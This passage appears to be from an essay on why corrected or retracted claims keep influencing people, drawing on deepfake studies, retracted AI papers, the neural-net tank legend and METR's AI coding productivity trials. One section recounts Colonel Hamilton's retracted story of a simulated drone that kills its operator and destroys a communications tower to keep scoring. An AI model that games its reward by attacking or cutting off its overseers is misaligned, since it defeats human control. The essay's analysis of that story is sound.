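Until recently, researchers had inferred these mental models from people's answers without trying to measure them separately. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) asked 435 people to read about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in the water. An early statement blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and a later one retracted the accusation. After each statement, participants answered open questions about how they understood the events. At the end, they rated how much they agreed with statements that fitted the accusation.

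The more an accusation persisted in someone's account right after the retraction, the more that person tended to agree with it at the end (a correlation of 0.57). This supports the model-updating account, but both measures concern the company's role, so some correlation would be likely under any theory. Hey and colleagues reply that the two measures overlap only moderately, and that people could answer the open questions without mentioning the accusation.

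In half of the groups, the account that people had formed before the retraction helped predict their final answers, beyond what their revised account predicted. Those participants apparently kept their original account alongside the revised one and used both, so retrieval may also matter.

The gap may also be unpleasant. In *The Role of Discomfort in the Continued Influence Effect of Misinformation*, Susmann and Wegener report that retractions made people feel psychological discomfort, and that people who felt more of it relied more on the retracted information. In a third study, changing how participants interpreted the discomfort changed how much they relied on the retracted information, which makes discomfort a plausible cause of that reliance. This fits the gap explanation, since an account that no longer makes sense is likely to cause discomfort.

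### When doubting the correction is reasonable

Someone who suspects that the correction is wrong has a reason to keep using the original report, so continued influence may not always be the failure that all these explanations describe. In the warehouse story, a reader may wonder why anyone would report gas cylinders in an empty closet. Connor Desai and Reimers point out that a correction without an explanation gives readers little reason to trust it more than the first report.

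Suppose a reader initially gives a 20% chance that the closet held paint and gas, which is odds of 1 to 4. The first report is four times as likely if the materials were there as if they were not, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent source then reports that the closet was empty. If it is as reliable as the first, the reader should divide the odds by 4 and return to 20%. If its report is only one and a half times as likely when the closet is empty as when it is full, the odds fall to

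$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{1}{1.5}\approx 0.67,$$

which is a probability of 40%. An experimenter would find that this reader was still influenced by a corrected report, and the reader would be right to be.

If the first source instead withdraws its own statement, the reader no longer has two reports to weigh. She should return to 20%, unless she suspects the source withdrew it for some reason other than the evidence, such as a threatened lawsuit.

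People do respond to the credibility of a correction's source. Ecker and Antonio (2021) found in *Can You Believe It?* that retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect, while the source's expertise did not change how well a retraction worked. In the waterworks experiment, the first source and the correcting source were each either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. People agreed more with the accusation when a journalist had made it and less when a journalist had retracted it. The two effects were about the same size, as they would be if people were weighing two independent reports.

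However, this happened only when participants knew the source *before* they read each statement. Those who learned the source afterwards showed no effect of credibility, even though they learned it well before the final questions. Careful weighing should have produced an effect in both groups, because a blogger's report is equally reliable whether the reader learns early or late that a blogger wrote it. Hey and colleagues think it unlikely that some participants forgot the late information, but they cannot rule it out.

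Distrust of a correction does not explain why people who say they believe it still rely on the original claim. Ecker and Antonio found that retracted claims continued to have a substantial influence even when participants rated the retractions as highly credible. Distrust therefore makes only part of the effect reasonable, and experimenters cannot tell how much unless they ask participants whether they believed the correction.

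### Warnings on deepfake videos

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) asked whether people discount a video when they know that AI fabricated it. Their three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official named John Carter appeared to admit to taking a bribe in secretly filmed footage. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess that someone had seen her eating meat.

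Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Both warnings came with a short explanation of the term. For comparison, some people in the first two experiments instead saw a genuine recording of an actor in which bar noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone rated the person's guilt on a seven-point scale, with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their rating. The table shows the share who both leaned towards guilt and cited the video's content.

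| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | – | 62.5% | – |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Warned viewers who believed it was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| Confession covered by noise | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

The specific warning helped a good deal, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the confession. Believing the warning made little difference. In the first experiment, the 52 warned viewers who thought the video was fake gave the same average guilt rating as the whole warned group. In the second experiment, the row for believers also includes people who read only the generic warning.

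Clark and Lewandowsky counted "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together, so some of these believers thought only that the video might be a deepfake. Those viewers could reasonably give the confession some weight. The researchers also acknowledge that the fictional setting creates a difficulty. The man, the video and the scenario were all made up, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Their written explanations gave no sign of such confusion, but people do not always know or report how they understood a task.

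Unlike in the warehouse fire, the warning in these experiments came first. Viewers had no earlier account to revise, so a failure to update cannot be the explanation. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that some people judge by what they see even after a warning. Most viewers who thought the video was fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and fewer mentioned the warning.

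*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. The deepfake showed a woman claiming she saw a politician drive away from a hit-and-run. People who watched it thought the politician was more likely to be guilty than people who had only read a briefing about the crash, even when the viewers had been warned that the video was AI-generated and its content was likely false.

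In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The introduction strongly affected how guilty people thought the politician was, and the reported statistics imply that this was true of warned viewers too. Her honesty is irrelevant if the video is fake, because she never made the accusation, so those viewers were apparently still weighing her testimony. A warning combined with the unflattering introduction reduced the video's effect by only about half, compared with no warning and the flattering introduction.

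The effect may depend on what the error is about. *Did he or didn't he* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted misinformation continues to affect people's impressions of a person. This may be because a false item in a list of unrelated facts about someone doesn't explain the other facts, so rejecting it leaves no event unexplained. By contrast, a viewer who rejects an accusation about a particular crash no longer knows who was driving.

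Warning people about the effect also has limits. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang report that the effect was smaller when people were told in advance, in detail, that corrected information tends to go on influencing reasoning. A general reminder that the media do not always check facts reduced it less. Adding an alternative explanation to the detailed warning reduced the effect further but did not eliminate it.

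Generic warnings can also do harm. In the second deepfake experiment, the generic warning did not make viewers more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt, including when the confession was genuine. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against such warnings.

### Whether repeating a claim strengthens it

A correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects, and repetition makes statements seem truer (the *illusory truth effect*). In a typical experiment, people read a list of true and false trivia statements and later rate the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. They rate the repeated statements as truer. In a meta-analysis called *The Truth About the Truth*, Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke (2010) found an average difference of about half a standard deviation between ratings of repeated and new statements.

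The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. This rule of thumb can be sensible, because if most of what people hear repeated is true, they have a little more reason to believe a statement they have heard before. The rule fails when they have heard a statement many times from sources that all copied one another, or when they already know it is false.

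Knowledge does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015) used false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition raised their truth ratings even among people who showed in a separate test that they knew the right answer. These people presumably did not recall what they knew before rating a statement that felt familiar. This resembles the retrieval explanation of continued influence, in which the correction is in memory but does not come to mind in time.

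These results led to a worry that corrections might strengthen the claims they repeat. Lewandowsky and colleagues warned in *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2012) that attempts to retract misinformation could increase belief in it. Later experiments have mostly not found such an increase when familiarity is the only possible cause. The hardest test involves people who have never heard the claim, because the correction itself makes it familiar to them. In *Can Corrections Spread Misinformation to New Audiences?* (2020), Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick ran three such experiments with 1,718 people and measured their beliefs up to a week later. Overall, people who had read a correction of a new claim were no more inclined to believe the claim than people who had read neither the claim nor the correction.

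In the 2019 warehouse study, people who had read only the correction still mentioned paint and gas, but they may not have believed that these caused the fire. They had to explain the fire from a story that offered few causes, and the correction had just named one. This result is compatible with the previous one if a correction seldom makes people believe a claim but can suggest it to someone who has few other explanations.

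Someone correcting a claim can therefore state it once, clearly marked as false. The evidence does not support repeating the claim without the correction, such as in a headline, because people who read only the headline will see the claim but not the correction.

### Correcting a claim about an AI tool

Suppose a paper describes a software company whose 20 engineers finished 100 tasks a month. After the company bought an AI coding tool, the total rose to 200, and the author credits the tool. A manager elsewhere has 10 engineers who finish 50 tasks a month. She expects her workload to double, and she decides to buy the tool and hire nobody. Then the author withdraws the paper.

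A colleague tells her that the author withdrew the study, and she believes him. But she still remembers a company whose output doubled after it bought the tool, and she knows of no other explanation. She may well leave the hiring line at zero in next year's budget.

The colleague could add that the paper's author had made a careless mistake or had lied to please the tool's maker. The manager would then know why the paper was wrong, but this probably would not help much. Connor Desai and Reimers tested both kinds of addition in the fire and crash stories and found no evidence that either worked better than a plain correction. Blaming the error on a lie might even have made some people suspicious of the corrector too. Neither addition explains what caused the fire, just as the colleague's would not explain what doubled the company's output.

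Suppose instead he tells her that the company had grown to 40 engineers by the time it finished 200 tasks a month. Each engineer finished five tasks a month both before and after the purchase. This gives her another cause for the doubling, as the gasoline-soaked rags did for the fire. The warehouse experiments suggest that she would then rely less on the tool when she plans. The participants were students reading a short story, so the benefit for a manager with a budget may be smaller. She might also keep mentioning the tool, as the students kept mentioning the paint.

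The alternative has to be true, so the colleague should not guess at one. The extra hiring doesn't prove that the tool was useless, since new engineers might have been slower without it.

If the author invented the data, the colleague should tell the manager outright that the company's output never doubled. "The author made it up" implies this, but a manager who keeps the doubling in mind will go on looking for its cause, and the tool is the cause she has already heard about.

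He can also ask her to redo the budget while they are talking. Without good evidence that the tool raises output, she should plan on five tasks per engineer. To finish 100 tasks a month, she needs 20 engineers, ten more than she has.

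## Retracted papers and unsourced stories that keep being repeated

A colleague may persuade the manager to stop using the doubled-output figure, but can't remove it from brochures, articles and other people's slides. Some readers will repeat the claim in their own writing without judging whether it is true.

### References copied from other references

Authors sometimes copy a reference from another paper's list without opening the work. *Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, uses misprints in citations of a famous 1973 physics paper to estimate how many do this. Of the paper's 4,300 citations, 196 had a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

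They reasoned that two authors would almost never make the same slip by chance, so anyone who repeated an earlier misprint must have copied it. That makes at least 151 copiers. If the other 45 all consulted the original or another trusted source, the share of citers who did so is

$$R \approx \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23.$$

A fuller model, in which people can also add new misprints while copying, gave 22% or 17%, depending on its assumptions. Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on about 20%.

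This figure is rough. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the number of possible misprints in a four-digit page number at 10,000, but if only one digit is wrong there are at most 36, nine alternatives in each of four places. Some repeated misprints may therefore be coincidences, although chance could hardly produce the same one 78 times. An author can also read a paper and later copy its reference from somewhere else, though Simkin and Roychowdhury think few did.

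Publishers usually put a retraction notice on the paper's own page, so an author who copies the reference never sees it. Even an author who looks for the paper may find a copy without the notice. Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021), in *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, searched for 46 retracted articles about Covid-19 and found unmarked copies of 27, 15 in full and 12 as abstracts only. Many of these copies were on preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. At least 60 websites still carried the full text of an article that linked Covid-19 to 5G phone networks. Nine of the 46 articles had been taken down for updating, so not all of them were discredited. In computer science, *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* reports that 98 of 120 retracted papers had at least one public version clearly labelled as retracted.

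A claim can also be repeated without a citation to its original source. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) describes an earlier case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. After the retraction, 35 papers described its methods or results, and 161 later papers cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so checking their reference lists against a database of retractions would not reveal the problem.

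### How often authors cite retracted papers

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, randomly sampled 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Other works had cited 212 of them (53%) a year or more after the retraction. The median paper received one such citation, and a single paper received 637 of the total of 2,210.

*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) reports that only about one in 200 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023 cite a paper retracted in an earlier year. It also compares 11,788 retracted papers with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio was 0.66 one year after retraction and 0.47 two years after. By then, their citation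 rate relative to the comparison papers had fallen by almost two-thirds ($0.47/1.3 \approx 0.36$).

Other studies make retraction look much less effective because they count citations differently. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* reports that 47.2% of all citations to retracted nursing papers came at least a year after retraction. But if a paper collects 10 citations a year for two years, is retracted, and then collects 3 a year for ten years, 60% of its citations come after retraction even though the yearly rate fell by 70%. Two years is a realistic gap, because more than half of the retractions in Hsiao and Schneider's data came within two years of publication.

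*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* suggests that retraction was not associated with fewer citations, on the grounds that citations accumulated over time after retraction. The total would grow unless citation stopped completely, so this does not show that the articles were cited as often after retraction as before.

Hsiao and Schneider collected 13,252 passages in open-access biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. The researchers searched for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" near the citation, or for a reference to the retraction notice, and checked each match by hand. This method would miss authors who criticised the paper in other words, but probably too few to change the result much.

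An author who cites a retracted paper without noting the retraction may not be endorsing its findings, and may only be mentioning it in passing. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, therefore classified 238 documents by their tone towards the retracted articles they cited, and found the great majority positive. This held even for articles retracted for fabricated data, and even though the publisher's site carried a clear notice. They had chosen articles with more than ten recent citations, so the result may not apply to the typical retracted paper. Gracia used an AI model for a similar analysis, but it failed the accuracy check he had set in advance, and he presents its 24 confirmed citations only as examples. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

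Journals also retract papers for reasons that don't cast doubt on their findings. Among about 12,600 retracted papers that Gracia matched to their notices, 11% of the notices mentioned plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. A plagiarised result may still be correct, and a later author who relies on it is not spreading a discredited claim.

Some authors may know of a retraction and still believe the result. *Countering False Beliefs*, by Chan, Jones and Albarracín, describes an experiment by Greitemeyer in which people read about a hypothesis that a real paper had supported, then learned that the paper had been retracted. They still believed the hypothesis more than a control group did, apparently because they had thought of their own explanations for it, as the firefighter students had. Citation counts alone cannot distinguish these authors from those who never heard of the retraction.

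Authors who cite a retracted paper are much more likely to mention the retraction if the paper is notorious. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal partially retracted the paper in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* reports that 38.2% of the works citing Wakefield's paper between 2005 and 2010 noted the partial retraction, and that 71.7% of those citing it between 2011 and 2018 noted the partial or full retraction.

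In general, retractions seem to reduce citations more when the paper is well known. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, matched 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and discipline that had as many citations at the time of the retraction. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more it lost afterwards. The proportional loss was also larger for papers with more than 30 earlier citations than for those with one to eight, though smaller differences between neighbouring groups could be due to chance. Highly cited papers also attracted more online attention around the time of retraction. Memon and colleagues suggest that people pass on news of a retraction mainly to those who already know the paper.

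### A famous paper about an AI tool

In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a famous paper on materials discovery by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics there. He had posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation" on the preprint server arXiv in November 2024. He wrote that a large, unnamed American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, who could specify the properties they wanted in a material and receive candidate recipes. The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data* lists his main results as 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. He also reported that the best scientists gained most and that the scientists enjoyed their work less.

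Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. Acemoglu, who had won a Nobel prize that year, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism, a technology news site. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, and a witness cited it to Congress the month it appeared.

Toner-Rodgers's results went against what the two economists had hoped or expected. Dugan and Lahart point out in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*The Wall Street Journal*, November 2025) that Autor hoped AI would narrow differences between workers, while Acemoglu doubted that it would raise productivity much.

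The first doubts that Dugan and Lahart describe came from Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. He thought the tool was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor.

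The professors looked into it and took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February. Meanwhile, Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He was still presenting his results at a workshop in March.

On 16 May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) publicly stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Only an author can ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, and MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to do so. He had not, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

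MIT did not publish its committee's findings, because student privacy law forbids it. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had forged only the agreement to use them. The reporters saw drafts in which the number of research teams fell from 421 to 221 within five months, which is hard to reconcile with his account. Even if he told the students the truth, the claim is still discredited, because no one else can vouch for the data.

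There is little evidence that people kept repeating the claim after MIT's statement. A page on Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official texts that referred to the paper, one from the Congressional Research Service dated 27 March 2025 and one from the European Central Bank dated 1 April. Both were written after Elkan had raised his doubts in private but weeks before MIT made any of this public, so their writers had no warning. The articles in The Decoder, Futurism and *The Wall Street Journal* that followed the statement are about the withdrawal, so they do not show the claim persisting either.

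A fair test would count only works submitted from, say, 2026 on that use the 44% figure as evidence. It would still miss people who repeated the figure without naming the paper, and readers who come across articles from April 2025, which won't mention the statement made in May unless someone has amended them.

### The neural network and the tanks

One of the best-known stories about AI has circulated for decades without a source, so nobody can name a paper and write to the server that hosts it, as MIT did.

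In a common version of the story, the US Army wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers take 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without. They train the network on half of each set and test it on the rest, which it classifies perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

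The story describes a real fault, which researchers call *dataset bias*. A network that used only the sky would classify all 100 held-back photographs correctly, because the weather matches the correct answer in those too. If half of the new photographs of each kind showed a cloudy sky, it would be right on 50% of them.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, collects versions of the story published over about 25 years. The table lists six.

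| Year | Teller | The network's task | What it learned instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus | Find tanks in a wood | Shadows, because the tanks stood in sunshine |
| 1998 | Neil Fraser | Find tanks behind trees | The colour of the sky, because the tanks stood under cloud |
| 2002 | A lecturer at Rice University | Tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in the Gulf War | Crisp photographs against fuzzy ones |
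| 2011 | Marvin Minsky | Find camouflaged tanks in a forest | Darker film, because of how someone had developed it |
| 2012 | Blay Whitby | Find tanks on an army range | The angle of morning and afternoon shadows |
| 2017 | Tomaso Poggio | Tell American tanks from Russian ones | Brightness, because the American tanks stood in sunshine |

One man even remembered hearing the story in 1984 about pigeons.

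A true story can also change as people retell it, so the contradictions alone do not prove that nothing happened. Gwern gives more weight to the missing source. When people telling the story cite anything, they cite a fairly recent book or article, often by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, which leads to no earlier source. Jeff Kaufman (2015) points out in *Detecting Tanks* that Dreyfus and his brother called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but in a book published that same year, Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words and left out "legend".

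Gwern found a similar change in a newer story whose source survives. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described a program that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They had deliberately built it badly to see whether people would notice. A year later, another writer presented it as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident.

### Where the tanks may have come from

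Gwern thinks the tank story grew out of a question. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk about a network that could detect tanks in a pair of pictures of the same field. He objected that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy, so the network might have learned only to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this.

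A real project fits the story's setting. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague named Randall built a system at Philco-Ford to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and that the promised funding then went to another group.

1. Fredkin puts his question at a talk about this project, and nobody there can answer it.
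2. Someone repeats the point to others and turns a possible flaw into an actual one.
3. The researchers cannot publish the results that might have refuted the rumour.
4. People who retell the story have to explain how the Army found out, so they supply the failed test, the Pentagon and the weather.
5. Dreyfus prints a polished version, and others copy that.

If Gwern is right that Fredkin's question was about the Philco-Ford project, the researchers had not made the mistake he suspected. The project's reports describe a processing step that removed overall brightness from the photographs, so brightness could hardly have revealed the answer. But Gwern inferred that link. Fredkin was recalling a meeting from half a century before and, in the passage Gwern quotes, did not name the speaker. If he had heard a different team, the Philco-Ford reports can't show whether his suspicion was correct.

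Something like the story may have happened. Kaufman first thought someone had made it up, partly because he believed such research could have begun only five to ten years before 1992, recently enough that people would still have remembered it. In 2017 a commenter showed him Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper, and Kaufman added a note that he had been wrong about the dates and that the paper looked like a possible source. The paper shows that an Army tank project existed, but it doesn't mention the failure.

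Another of Minsky's anecdotes offers better support. A friend in Italy had trained an early network to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the notes in one corner of the page differed between the two sets. His friend checked and agreed that the network had used this difference. Minsky could describe his own part in this discovery, whereas he placed the tank story at an unnamed institution "here in the United States".

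So some early network quite likely learned the wrong feature, and one may have done so with tanks. Even then, the familiar story would belong with the claims that never had evidence, because no one who tells it has shown that it comes from such an event.

### Why people keep telling it

Teachers who want to warn students about dataset bias can use documented cases. Gwern mentions a study by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a program to recognise cars in one collection of images, and its score fell from 57% to 36% when they tested it on another.

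These cases are less appealing to retell than the tank story. A drop from 57% to 36% has no punchline, and the watermark example requires explaining where the photographs came from. The tank story is easy to follow and has generals, a triumph and a humiliation. Kaufman adds that it lets listeners feel cleverer than the experts of the day, which he takes as a reason to be suspicious of the story.

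Many people who repeat the tank story do not believe it or do not mind whether it is true, so evidence against it gives them no reason to stop. Whitby introduced it as a "famous AI urban myth", and Fraser wrote in 1998 that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". Readers may remember the story but forget the disclaimer, and repetition then makes the story seem truer (the illusory truth effect).

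### The drone that killed its operator

A newer military story began in a similar way, but it had a known speaker who could retract it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, head of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said a human operator sometimes ordered the drone not to fire, so it killed the operator to keep scoring. When its trainers penalised that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the orders.

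The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, published a summary, and news outlets around the world soon repeated the story. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

Hamilton was the only known source for the simulation, so his correction leaves no evidence that it took place, even though he worked for the Air Force and had reason to agree with it. People had retold his thought experiment as a real event, as they had Fredkin's question, but this time within days and partly because of how he had worded it.

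### Whether a false example of a true point does harm

Fraser's attitude has some merit. Teachers often invent examples, such as the frictionless pulleys in physics problems, and people accept them. An invented network can show how dataset bias works just as well as a real one.

Unlike a thought experiment, a real case is evidence that a fault occurs in practice. If Hamilton's drone had existed, it would have shown that a training process can lead a system to attack its operator without anyone suggesting the idea. As a thought experiment, the story shows only that such an attack would earn points under its rules. It doesn't show whether a system would discover this or whether its designers would choose such rules. Readers who mistake the story for a test result will be too confident that both would happen.

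The tank story can also mislead people about how common and severe dataset bias is. A student who hears one version about a forest and another about the Gulf War may think the failure happened twice, when it may never have happened. In most versions the network becomes useless, whereas Torralba and Efros's car recogniser lost about a third of its score. Gwern argues that the story exaggerates a real problem, and that if dataset bias often ruined working systems, people would have plenty of real examples to tell. But companies seldom publicise their failures, which weakens that last argument.

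Different versions of the story have different lessons. In some, the network fails on photographs that the researchers had held back from the original set. This suggests that it had memorised its examples (*overfitting*), which testing on held-back photographs is the right way to detect. In the common version, the network passes that test but fails on photographs from elsewhere. A student who learns the first kind may conclude that a held-back test is enough, which is the mistake that the common version is used to warn against.

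A listener who later learns that the tank story is a legend may also dismiss the warning it illustrated. That would be a mistake, because the watermark and car recogniser cases still support it, but she may never have heard of them. A teacher can avoid this by using one of those cases instead, or by presenting the tank story as a hypothetical.

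## Accurate findings that go out of date

A sound finding about AI can become a false claim about the present without anyone making anything up. Suppose a study finds that some programmers were slower with the AI tools of a particular year. People who repeat the result leave out the year, the tools and the kind of programmer, and say that AI slows programmers. That claim is superseded once it no longer describes the systems people use. Checking for a retraction won't reveal this, because the original finding is still true of its time and the researchers have nothing to retract.

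### A trial with the tools of early 2025

A well-known claim of this kind comes from a trial by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

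Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. Programmers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. The work took place between February and June 2025. Most participants used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models of the time.

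Randomisation kept the programmers from saving the easiest tasks for AI. And because they had described the tasks beforehand, nobody could look more productive by writing longer code or by splitting one job into several. The researchers estimated

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI not allowed}} - 1,$$

so a positive figure means that AI slowed people down. They found a slowdown of 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI had turned out slightly harder by the programmers' own forecasts, and the 19% allows for that.

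The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought they needed 80 minutes with it when they needed 119. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI. They knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The tools were unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warned that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models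 might speed up these same programmers.

### How the date and the programmers drop out

METR anticipated this problem. In a post about how it had worded the result, METR (2025) said it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". It considered a title for the main graph that said only that developers overestimate the speed-up, but decided this would play down something it had measured. Because it expected many people to see only the graph, it put as much context as it could into the title and subtitle.

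METR's summary of the paper was easier to quote without its qualifications. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quoted two sentences of it. In the first, METR mentions early-2025 tools and experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. In the second, it reports that "when developers use AI tools, they take 19% longer than without". In *AI makes them slower*, cocoaphony (2025) quoted only the second. That blogger did give the paper's title, which contains the date, and thought the gap between belief and measurement mattered more than the slowdown. The tools were also still recent in July 2025. But anyone who copied the quotation from that post got a present-tense sentence about developers in general.

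Fortune stretched the result further, presenting it as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient. All 16 participants were programmers.

A year later, the same figure was still appearing as news. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (July 2026) has a headline that means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The article describes the programmers and their projects accurately, but it gives no date for the data and calls the tools "current". The headline's percentage is also slightly wrong, because taking 19% longer means getting 16% less done per hour ($1/1.19 \approx 0.84$). IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* repeats the 19% without a date, though it attributes the figure to "some developers".

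### The second experiment

METR had meanwhile started a new experiment in August 2025 to measure the effect again with newer tools. It reported the results on 24 February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones took part, and METR collected data on more than 800 tasks. As before, negative figures in the table mean that people took less time with AI.

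| Experiment | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new programmers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new groups were faster with AI on average, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the averages unreliable, mainly because the study was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

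Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes each and the other four to 50 minutes each, which saves her 23% of the total time. If she submits only the first six to an experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%, however well they randomise.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while they did something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done that way.

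Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was likely helping programmers more in early 2026 than its early-2025 estimates showed. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase and thinks its estimates are probably too low.

### Misreadings in both directions

Some readers took this update as confirmation of the slowdown. In *Vibe Coding*, a long review of research on AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) wrote that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged". They apparently misread the new estimate as an 18% slowdown, close to the original 19%. It was an 18% speedup, so the two estimates are 37 percentage points apart. The mistake was easy to make because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which in ordinary English would be a slowdown. But the same paragraph of METR's update begins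 by stating that the raw results show some evidence for a speedup.

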